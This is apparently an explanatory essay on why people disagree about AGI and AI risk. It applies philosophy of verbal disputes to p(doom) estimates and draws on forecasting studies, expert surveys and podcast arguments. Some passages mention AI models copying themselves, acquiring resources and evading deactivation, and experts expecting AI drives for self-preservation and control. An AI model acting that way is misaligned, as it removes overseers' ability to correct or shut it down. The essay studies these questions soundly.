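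Slow adoption does not protect against misuse. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their reassurance therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Automated tools have been better than humans at finding certain software flaws for years, and defenders, who have better access to their own systems, have gained a great deal from them. But schools, hospitals and power grids often lack the staff to use such tools, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect a difficult transition.

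Because abilities are so uneven, a system's overall distance from AGI is a poor guide to the harm it could do. An AI with no long-term memory could fail the ten-domain definition and still write a cyberattack on a bank in a single session. Some AI companies therefore set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company had decided to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

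Brockman made his remark about "the AGI era" that same week. The talk of AGI led mainly to an argument, while the Critical label led to restrictions on who could use the model. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that an announcement of AGI gives nobody a reason to act. It also counts against any broader claim that capability thresholds don't matter, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that claim and are working on early warnings for specific abilities.

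Narrow thresholds have their own problems. The company that wants to sell the model writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. A threshold also covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restricting access to the best models achieves much for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind them. Both researchers would use those months to strengthen defences.

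### What counts as a catastrophe

The harm in these arguments is as loosely defined as the milestone. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. The philosopher Toby Ord counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, since most of the debate is about that. This would make the term clearer, but it would exclude a world in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, which many who worry about AI would consider nearly as bad.

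The ambiguity is worst in "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a disaster. People often quote a single number without saying which outcome counts, by what date, or whether they assume AGI arrives.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. If it arrives, she gives a 5% chance of extinction this century, a further 10% chance that people survive but permanently lose control, and a further 15% chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions but from which civilisation recovers. For simplicity, she ignores disasters from AI that falls short of AGI.

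| What "doom" includes | If AGI arrives | Overall, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 5% | 4% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 15% | 12% |
| Any of the three disasters | 30% | 24% |

A forecaster could honestly report a p(doom) of 4% or 30% with the same beliefs, depending on the definition she used. Two forecasters who agree about everything could therefore give estimates that differ by more than seven times, and two who both say 12% might have very different futures in mind.

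A precise definition would remove this confusion, but it would not make the number trustworthy. In their 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates make speculation look like measurement. This objection applies as much to a carefully defined 4% as to a vague one.

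## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about the world

Two forecasters with the same beliefs can give different values of p(doom) because they are counting different disasters. Their disagreement ends once they say which disasters they mean. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. Other disagreements about AI would continue however carefully people chose their words. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart because both sound like disagreements about machines.

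In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so the argument should end once people separate the two meanings.

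Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the people arguing as well as the sentence they are arguing about. "Astra is AGI" could start a verbal dispute between two engineers who agree about everything the model can do, or a substantive one between two who share a definition of AGI but disagree about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar job.

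### Banning the word

The obvious remedy is to ask both sides for definitions, but people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore recommends a "method of elimination":

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and check that this disagreement was part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there isn't one, the dispute was verbal, with a rare exception.

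The check in the second step matters because any two people disagree about something. As a rough guide, a disagreement about a new sentence was part of the original dispute if accepting the new sentence would lead both people to accept the old one, and rejecting it would lead both to reject the old one. People who argued about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer could have continued without the word "murderer", since they disagreed about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size and orbit. If the only question left is how astronomers should use the word "planet", Chalmers counts the dispute as verbal.

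The new sentence may contain another ambiguous word. If two people replace "AGI" with "AI that can do most jobs", they may find that they disagree about what counts as a job, and then they have to replace "job" as well.

For arguments about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with a numbered version for each definition. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants and another defines it as being the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask whether they disagree about either. If one thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom₂ and the other doesn't, they have found a real disagreement. If they agree about how valuable each kind of freedom is and what it makes possible, but one still insists that only freedom₂ is *really* freedom, they seem to disagree only about how people use the word.

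Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had recommended a similar practice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Albert claims that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry denies it. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says that nobody hears it, and both are right. But if Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live, they will still disagree whichever words they avoid.

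Yudkowsky's rule is stricter in one way, because he warns against inventing a new word to replace the banned one, and a numbered term is a new word. He wants people to describe what they would observe and how the thing they mean would work. Numbered terms are convenient in a long argument, but someone who has written "AGI₂" twenty times may no longer remember what it stands for.

Banning a word can also reveal that people only seemed to agree. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether AI would arrive within thirty years. He thought they might discover a serious conflict if they then had to describe what they expected without words like "computers" or "think". The agreement about "strong AGI" between Kapoor and Narayanan and the *AI 2027* group is also partly only apparent, because the two camps picture it differently.

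The exception in the third step concerns words so basic that nothing can replace them. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to express a moral disagreement, but they would still disagree. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. "AGI" probably isn't such a word, since people introduced it by explaining it in other words. But some people explain AGI as a machine that truly understands or is conscious, and they may be unable to put "understands" or "conscious" in simpler terms. This doesn't show that they mean nothing by those words.

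People can also be too quick to call a dispute verbal. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the diagnosis seems to imply that the parties should declare the dispute over, or at least accept that it matters less than they thought. This is convenient for anyone who wants the argument to stop. For example, a company could answer a warning about its next model by saying that its critics merely define AGI differently. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that the charge carries a heavy burden of proof in philosophy, where people usually choose their words carefully. Public arguments about AI are less careful, but anyone who calls one verbal should still be able to list the facts both sides agree on.

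### When a word is worth arguing about

A verbal dispute can have serious consequences. Chalmers cites contracts, laws and words such as "torture", which change how people regard whatever they apply to.

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) explains how two people can mean different things by a word and still have a real disagreement. In one example, Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are making and agree about its taste, but Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. Each may be right by their own standard of "spicy", but they are arguing about which standard to use. The choice matters because once the cooks in a kitchen agree to call a dish spicy, they usually stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, an argument about how people ought to use a word, carried on by using it.

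Their other examples have higher stakes. Two people can know exactly what waterboarding involves and disagree about whether it is torture. One follows the United Nations, which counts severe physical or mental suffering as torture when it is inflicted to obtain information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or the permanent loss of an important bodily function. Even if they noted that they were using two definitions, they would still have to decide which one should govern the treatment of prisoners.

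How people already use a word is a separate, factual question. A visitor might ask what counts as tall in another country, and a survey could likewise show what most AI researchers mean by "AGI". The survey could not determine what the word should mean in a rule nobody has written yet.

Some disputes about the word "AGI" have practical consequences. Suppose a company's board has promised an outside safety review as soon as the company builds AGI. Its engineers have a system that does excellent work but can't remember anything from the previous week. They agree about all of its test results but disagree about whether it is AGI. If they decide that it is, the review goes ahead. But many people who argue about AGI online have no such decision to make, so their choice of definition may change nothing.

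Plunkett and Sundell separate the topic of an argument from the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to decide which car to buy. The engineers are arguing about a word, but their reason may be that some of them think the system is dangerous. Discussing the danger directly would be more useful, unless the board's promise means they have to settle how the word applies.

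One objection to treating a dispute about AGI as a dispute about words is that the people arguing generally think they are talking about machines. Plunkett and Sundell reply that ordinary speakers are often wrong about how their own language works. That is reasonable, but it makes the diagnosis hard to refute, because the speakers' denials no longer count for much. How they use the word is better evidence. If two people still apply it differently after agreeing on all the relevant facts, they probably mean different things by it.

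Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. AI provides examples of both points. Two people who agree on what "AGI" means can still disagree about whether anyone should build it. Two editors can argue about which definition to print in a glossary when they care only about which is easier to read, so their dispute is not about values. Metalinguistic negotiation explains why some arguments over the word "AGI" are worth having, but agreeing on a definition would not resolve disagreements about what people want from AI.

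### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, proposed that an important group of concepts leads to endless disputes. Art and social justice are common examples. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, lists the main conditions. The concept must imply a value judgment, be complex enough for reasonable people to weigh its parts differently, and remain open to revision. The people who disagree must know that they disagree, and they must share an original example that each side claims to represent faithfully. Bowker explains that disagreement is a defining feature of such concepts, and that better data or sharper definitions won't remove it.

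*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that AGI partly fits the criteria for an essentially contested concept. Calling a system intelligent praises it, intelligence has many parts, new systems lead people to revise the concept, and the rival sides know the term is contested and take advantage of this. The paper leaves open whether the rival sides share an original example.

Critics who disagree about what art is can point to the same great paintings, but people who disagree about what AGI is can't point to an earlier AGI that everyone accepts. Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, but the human mind is a poor substitute for a shared example, partly because the definitions don't agree on which humans to use.

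Another reason to doubt that the dispute is endless is that almost everyone would call a machine AGI if it did every job better than any person, learned new ones from less experience and never forgot anything important. That includes most people who now set the standard very high. No painting could end the argument about art in this way. Philosophers also disagree about whether Gallie showed that any concept is essentially contested. Aguilera Briones needs only the weaker claim that more evidence about what AI can do won't be enough to end the argument. The quarrel over Astra in September 2026 supports that claim, since people disagreed even though many of the model's results were public.

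### Huang and Marcus without the word "AGI"

In spring 2026, months before his post about Astra, Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which briefly goes viral and then "kind of dies away". He conceded that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia is 0%".

The same article quotes an October 2025 lecture by Gary Marcus, posted online the following March. Marcus said society was making "truly massive bets" on the premise that AGI is close, which he thought was wrong. The article also quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described himself as "70 to 80% there". Brockman expected that within a couple of years AI would do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven.

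One of the three men therefore seems to think AGI is here, another that it is nearly here, and the third that it is not close. The table lists their claims reworded without the word "AGI".

| Claim | Huang | Brockman | Marcus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent can create an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Unstated by two of them |
| 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia | No | Not stated | Not stated, but his criticisms suggest no | Huang and Marcus probably agree |
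| AI still fails at some very basic tasks | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Brockman and Marcus agree |
| More training will keep bringing large improvements | Not stated | Yes | No, the trend is fading | Disputed |
| Within about two years, AI will do almost any intellectual task on a computer | Not stated | Yes | Not stated, but probably no | Probably disputed |
| The huge investment in AI is justified | Not stated | Not stated | No, if it depends on AGI being close | Unstated by two of them |

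Huang and Marcus do not contradict each other anywhere in the table, but they weren't answering each other, so this could just mean that nobody asked them the same questions. The billion-dollar app is the best place to look for a disagreement, because Huang's claim that AGI has arrived depends on it. Even if Marcus accepted that an agent could create such an app, he would still deny that AGI had arrived, since he helped write the much stricter ten-domain definition. At least part of their argument is therefore about what "AGI" means. If Marcus also doubts that an agent could create the app, they disagree about the facts as well.

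Brockman and Marcus would both have said in spring 2026 that AGI had not arrived, but they expected very different things from the next two years. If AI can do almost any intellectual task on a computer by 2028, Marcus will have been wrong about how far current methods could go, whatever anyone calls the result. Huang and Brockman gave different answers about whether AGI had arrived, but they may not disagree about the technology at all. Anyone who sorted the three men by their use of "AGI" would put Brockman with Marcus and miss the disagreement between those two about the future, which matters most.

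The word "AGI" could still mislead people. Let AGI₁ be Huang's app-building agent and AGI₂ a system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains. An investor counting on AGI₂ might hear that "AGI" has been achieved and invest more, although Huang has claimed only that AGI₁ exists. Huang would have said nothing false by his own definition, but Marcus would still have good reason to object to his use of the word. This part of their argument is a metalinguistic negotiation.

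Huang's concession about Nvidia is also ambiguous. He may think the agents lack something an ordinary workforce has, such as the ability to pursue a plan for years, and Marcus would probably agree. Or he may only mean that Nvidia is an extraordinary company, which almost any group of 100,000 people would also fail to build. It would be more informative to ask both men whether the agents could run an ordinary engineering company for ten years without human help, a question they could answer without mentioning AGI.

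### Does the argument over AGI show that it is near?

A short post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, treats disagreement about whether AGI has arrived as evidence that it is close. It compares AGI to a trip to New York. People planning the trip from far away can easily agree on where they are going. As they get closer, "New York" becomes too vague, and they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which theatre. On this argument, people could use "AGI" without much trouble while it was far away, and they disagree now because it is close enough for the differences in what they meant to matter.

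People rarely argue about whether a man of 150 cm or 210 cm is tall, but they may well argue about a man of 180 cm. If "AGI" is vague in the same way, we should expect the most arguments about borderline systems.

A commenter turned the idea into a formula. Let A mean that AGI has arrived, as people typically understand the term, and let C mean that people widely disagree about whether it has. V measures how likely such disagreement is without AGI, compared with how likely it is with AGI:

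V = P(C | not A) / P(C | A)

If p is the probability one gave to A before noticing the disagreement, Bayes's theorem gives the new probability:

P(A | C) = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − p)/p)

The argument depends on whether people would be arguing like this even if AGI had not arrived. Suppose p is 10%. If disagreement is ten times as likely when AGI has arrived as when it has not, V is 0.1 and the probability that AGI has arrived rises to 53%. If disagreement is almost as likely without AGI, with V at 0.8, the probability rises only to 12%.

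The record suggests they would. In 2023, a team at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model did and argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. Anyone who thinks GPT-4 fell well short of AGI, as its low ten-domain score suggests, has to accept that fierce disagreement can arise without AGI, so V can't be very small. A defender could answer that AGI was already near in 2023, or that the argument has grown much louder since. But companies now have far more money at stake and more reason to announce AGI, which could make the argument louder even if AGI were still distant.

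Another commenter objected that disagreement about what the Second Coming will look like hardly shows that it is about to happen. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that builds Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would capture most of a star's energy, so other people's arguments about whether AGI has arrived give him no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon. The defender of the formula agreed that the evidence concerns only the typical meaning of the term, and that calling an event AGI doesn't make it more likely.

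The comparison with New York fails for a similar reason. Brooklyn and Broadway are close together, so a traveller near one is near the other, but AI may meet some definitions of AGI decades before others. Arguments can begin as soon as a system meets the easiest popular definition and continue until a system meets the hardest. The present disagreement is good evidence that AI has met, or nearly met, at least one definition that many people accept. Someone who cares about a stricter definition needs separate evidence.

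### Four kinds of dispute

These methods distinguish four kinds of dispute, although one conversation can contain several. Only studies of real arguments can show how common each kind is.

| Kind of dispute | What remains without the contested word | Example | How to make progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely verbal | No disagreement | Two forecasters with the same beliefs give a p(doom) of 4% and 30% | Say which disasters each number includes |
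| Partly verbal | A smaller or different disagreement | Ana and Ben's dates for AGI are 28 years apart, partly because they define it differently | Have both people date the same milestones |
| Substantive | The same disagreement | Brockman and Marcus expect different things from further training | Agree in advance on results that would count for each side, then wait for them |
| Over which concept to use | A disagreement about which meaning should govern a decision | Engineers argue about whether a system with no long-term memory should trigger the board's safety review | Ask what the review is for, and choose the meaning that serves that purpose |

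## What studies of AI risk disagreements have found

If a dispute about AI risk is only about words, it should end once both sides forecast the same precisely described event. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to trying this in April and May 2023. It gave 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI a common definition of catastrophe and asked them to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents look together for evidence that would change their minds.

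*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of eleven people. The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk. The "concerned" were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

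Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute counted only human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, which it defined as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. Anyone who normally uses p(doom) for something milder had to use this definition instead.

At the start, the median forecasts were 0.10% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. Eight weeks later they were 0.12% and 20%, so the concerned group still thought a catastrophe more than 150 times as likely. Even this small change was not all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

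The institute had seen the same thing in a larger tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, both sides held roughly the same views as when they began.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in follow-up surveys. People in a purely verbal dispute usually can't do this, which suggests that the two groups were not talking past each other. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

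The study did much less to ensure that participants meant the same thing by advanced AI. It defined "powerful AI" as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Both groups expected such a system by 2100, the sceptics with a probability of 90% and the concerned group with 88%. Karger warned that the groups may have read the definition differently and imagined systems of very different ability. This could explain part of the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe, even though they were forecasting the same catastrophe.

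### Evidence that could arrive by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar independent body would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. In the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average reduce this gap by about 5%, to about 21.5 points.

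The sceptics gave this event only about a 1% chance. If it happened, however, they would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%, so both groups regarded it as a bad sign. (Its wording leaves some room for argument too. A model might "evade deactivation" by renting computers from several companies, or it might have to break into secure data centres, which is much harder.)

The answer to a question can change one person's forecast a great deal without narrowing a disagreement between two people. Jhrosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance. Her forecast falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is still 25%, as consistent beliefs require. The institute found a question about as informative as this one for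 at least half the people in each group. But if a sceptic also gave the event a 20% chance, and she would remain the more worried of the two either way, neither could expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink on average. A question can be expected to bring two such people closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

Disagreement about several steps of an argument at once may help explain the gap. The usual case for catastrophe has five premises. If a concerned person gives each one a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and a sceptic gives each one 25%, multiplying the five chances gives 24% for the concerned person and 0.1% for the sceptic. These are almost exactly the medians at the start of the study. If both then learned that one premise was certainly true, their forecasts would rise to 32% and 0.4%, widening the gap in percentage points. Participants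 didn't necessarily reason this way, but the example suggests why no single observation before 2030 was likely to resolve much of the disagreement.

According to Jhrosenberg and colleagues, the groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI will far surpass people in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These are all questions about the world rather than about definitions. "Far surpass" is vague, but it is hard to see how any reading of it could explain a 150-fold difference.

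Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it might be conformity.

The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. Nearly all the sceptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of worry. The forecasts date from the spring of 2023, before most of the AI systems that people now argue about.

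### Changing the question from 2100 to the next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and more kinds of disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave a 30% chance. These outcomes included human extinction, the population falling by at least half, and average self-rated well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

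The groups gave different answers about 2100 even with a detailed definition in front of them, so their disagreement was not just about what "AI risk" means. They gave similar answers only to a different question. Two doctors can likewise agree on what a hip replacement is and that a patient will eventually need one, but disagree about whether she will need it this year.

The two groups gave similar thousand-year forecasts but may still disagree widely about when harm would come and how severe it would be. If the sceptics' 30% were spread over the thousand years at a constant yearly rate, the chance of a severe outcome by 2100 would be about 2.7%. They put the chance of existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, so they must expect most of the danger to come later, or to consist of outcomes less final than extinction or collapse, or both. The same calculation for the concerned group gives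 3.9%, yet they forecast a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. They seem to expect about half of their thousand-year risk in the first 77 years, though medians of separate questions can't be compared exactly.

Because the period and the list of outcomes changed together, the combined figures don't show which change had the larger effect. The 2022 tournament varied the outcome but kept the date at 2100. Its questions covered disasters from any source, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. According to figures Karger gave to Rodriguez and Harris, experts put the chance of extinction at 6% and superforecasters at 1%. For a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, the forecasts were 20% and 9%. Under this broader definition, the ratio between the groups' forecasts was smaller, falling from six to about two, but the difference was larger, rising from 5 percentage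 points to 11.

Some of the "sceptics" objected to that label. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Somebody who knew only the labels "concerned" and "sceptical" would probably assume that the sceptics saw no cause for concern. The participants could easily have cleared up that misunderstanding, but they would still have disagreed about the risk by 2100.

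### Worldviews and pictures of AI

Jhrosenberg and colleagues found that disagreements about how to think about the future underlay the disagreements about AI. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and so considered rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the example of humans, a more intelligent species that wiped out large mammals on most continents, and so expected trouble once AI is far more capable than people. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

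People with different worldviews can agree on every definition and still draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A worldview may also influence which definition someone finds natural, since a person who expects gradual change won't find much use for a milestone that marks an abrupt change. The study didn't examine this possibility, and it doesn't show that worldviews cause people's forecasts. People might come up with these worldviews when asked to justify forecasts they already hold.

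Field (2025) found a related division in a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. Those in the cluster Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will lack goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

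These clusters show which opinions go together, but they don't divide the experts into two camps. On average, respondents were close to neutral on whether future AIs will be tools and whether the risks are overstated. At least a fifth held opinions from both clusters, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These two opinions are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

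"Tool" and "agent" are probably partly definitions of AI and partly predictions about it. Field defined AGI for all respondents as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists, but most of the nine statements refer instead to "AIs", "future AIs" or "advanced AIs". A respondent who pictured a chatbot could therefore disagree about the off switch with one who pictured an autonomous scientist, even if they agreed about each system. One respondent thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that people who warn of it are talking only about large language models. But whether future AIs will have goals of their own is also a substantive question, and it would remain even if everyone pictured the same system.

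Field also measured how well the experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety research.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with almost any goal to seek things such as self-preservation | 63% |
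| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew these concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If that were right, explaining the concepts would be an easy way to reduce the disagreement.

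The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, or about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry could also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the reading causing the worry. And people can have an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

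In a small experiment, Field had respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rate the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to establish that the readings had any effect. This suggests that explaining a term is not enough to change respondents' opinions. It doesn't refute the idea that knowledge matters, because one short passage teaches little about a field.

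About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed answered the survey, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. Only 9% of respondents, roughly ten people, were safety researchers, so comparisons between them and everyone else depend on very few answers. Most of these safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

### Where the arguments of podcast guests diverge

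*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined arguments people had already made about AI rather than asking them why they disagree. It used interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their outputs and made the final decision.

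The researchers sort premises into five types.

| Type | What it claims | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | One thing brings about or prevents another | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail |
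| Definitional | What a word means or what belongs in a category | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable |

To study the debate on existential risk, the models paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. For each of the 9,182 pairs, they took three steps:

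1. Decide whether the conclusions conflict, by asking whether one person could hold both. If so, set the pair aside. The models found a conflict in 82% of pairs.
2. Look for "divergences", places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same proposition, and label each with one of the five types.
3. Separate the "root" divergences from the rest. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers had settled another one.

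The researchers work through the example of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and that LeCun considers it effectively zero.

In his interview, LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expects AI to become as smart as a cat before it's as smart as a person, with engineers adding safeguards along the way. He compared this to the turbojet, which became safe through decades of refinement, not because somebody discovered a general principle of jet safety. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence permanently is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that control would require the most complex software ever made to run without a bug for a hundred years or more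 while modifying itself.

The models found seven divergences between these arguments, of which three were roots:

- Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- If some AIs go rogue, can good AIs stop them and make the damage recoverable? (causal)
- People have always found countermeasures to dangerous new technology. Does this pattern apply to a disaster that leaves no second chance? (factual)

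The other four, including the one over the turbojet and the perpetual motion machine, depend on whether growth is gradual. Koçak and colleagues point out that both men consider human extinction unacceptable, so their disagreement does not come from their values.

The models' analysis seems right, but it may omit a difference in meaning. Yampolskiy denies that anyone can *guarantee* safety forever. LeCun says that people can *manage* the risk, and he doesn't claim that a turbojet never fails. If we apply Chalmers's method and ban the words "control" and "safe", we can accept both claims: people can make the risk small, but they can never make it zero. The two conclusions conflict only if any remaining risk is intolerable, or if small failures eventually add up to a fatal one. Yampolskiy seems to believe something like this, because he thinks the first serious failure could be the last. So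 the two men do disagree about whether failures are recoverable, as the models found, but some of the apparent conflict comes from their different standards of safety.

### How often definitions were the root

The models repeated this comparison for debates about employment and about human relationships, including AI companionship. The table shows the average breakdown of root divergences in each pair of conflicting arguments.

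| Type of root divergence | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

In the debate on existential risk, about two thirds of the roots of disagreement concerned what will happen or what causes what, and only 4% concerned definitions. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, so people disagreed about facts much less than the number of factual claims would suggest. Definitions made up 5.5% of the premises, so they caused disagreement about as often as their frequency would predict.

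The models also grouped the arguments on each side by the causal story behind them, and the result looks much like Field's two clusters. The most common pessimistic story, which appeared in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace humanity. One optimistic story was that nobody can see a credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Another was that AI will have no drive to dominate because it comes from human design rather than natural selection.

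In the debate about relationships with AI, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. In a separate interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such measurements, but he was worried because he thinks real human interaction is preferable. They disagree about whether comfort from a machine is worth the same as comfort from a person. The models labelled this disagreement evaluative, though it could equally be described as a definitional disagreement about what counts as genuine connection.

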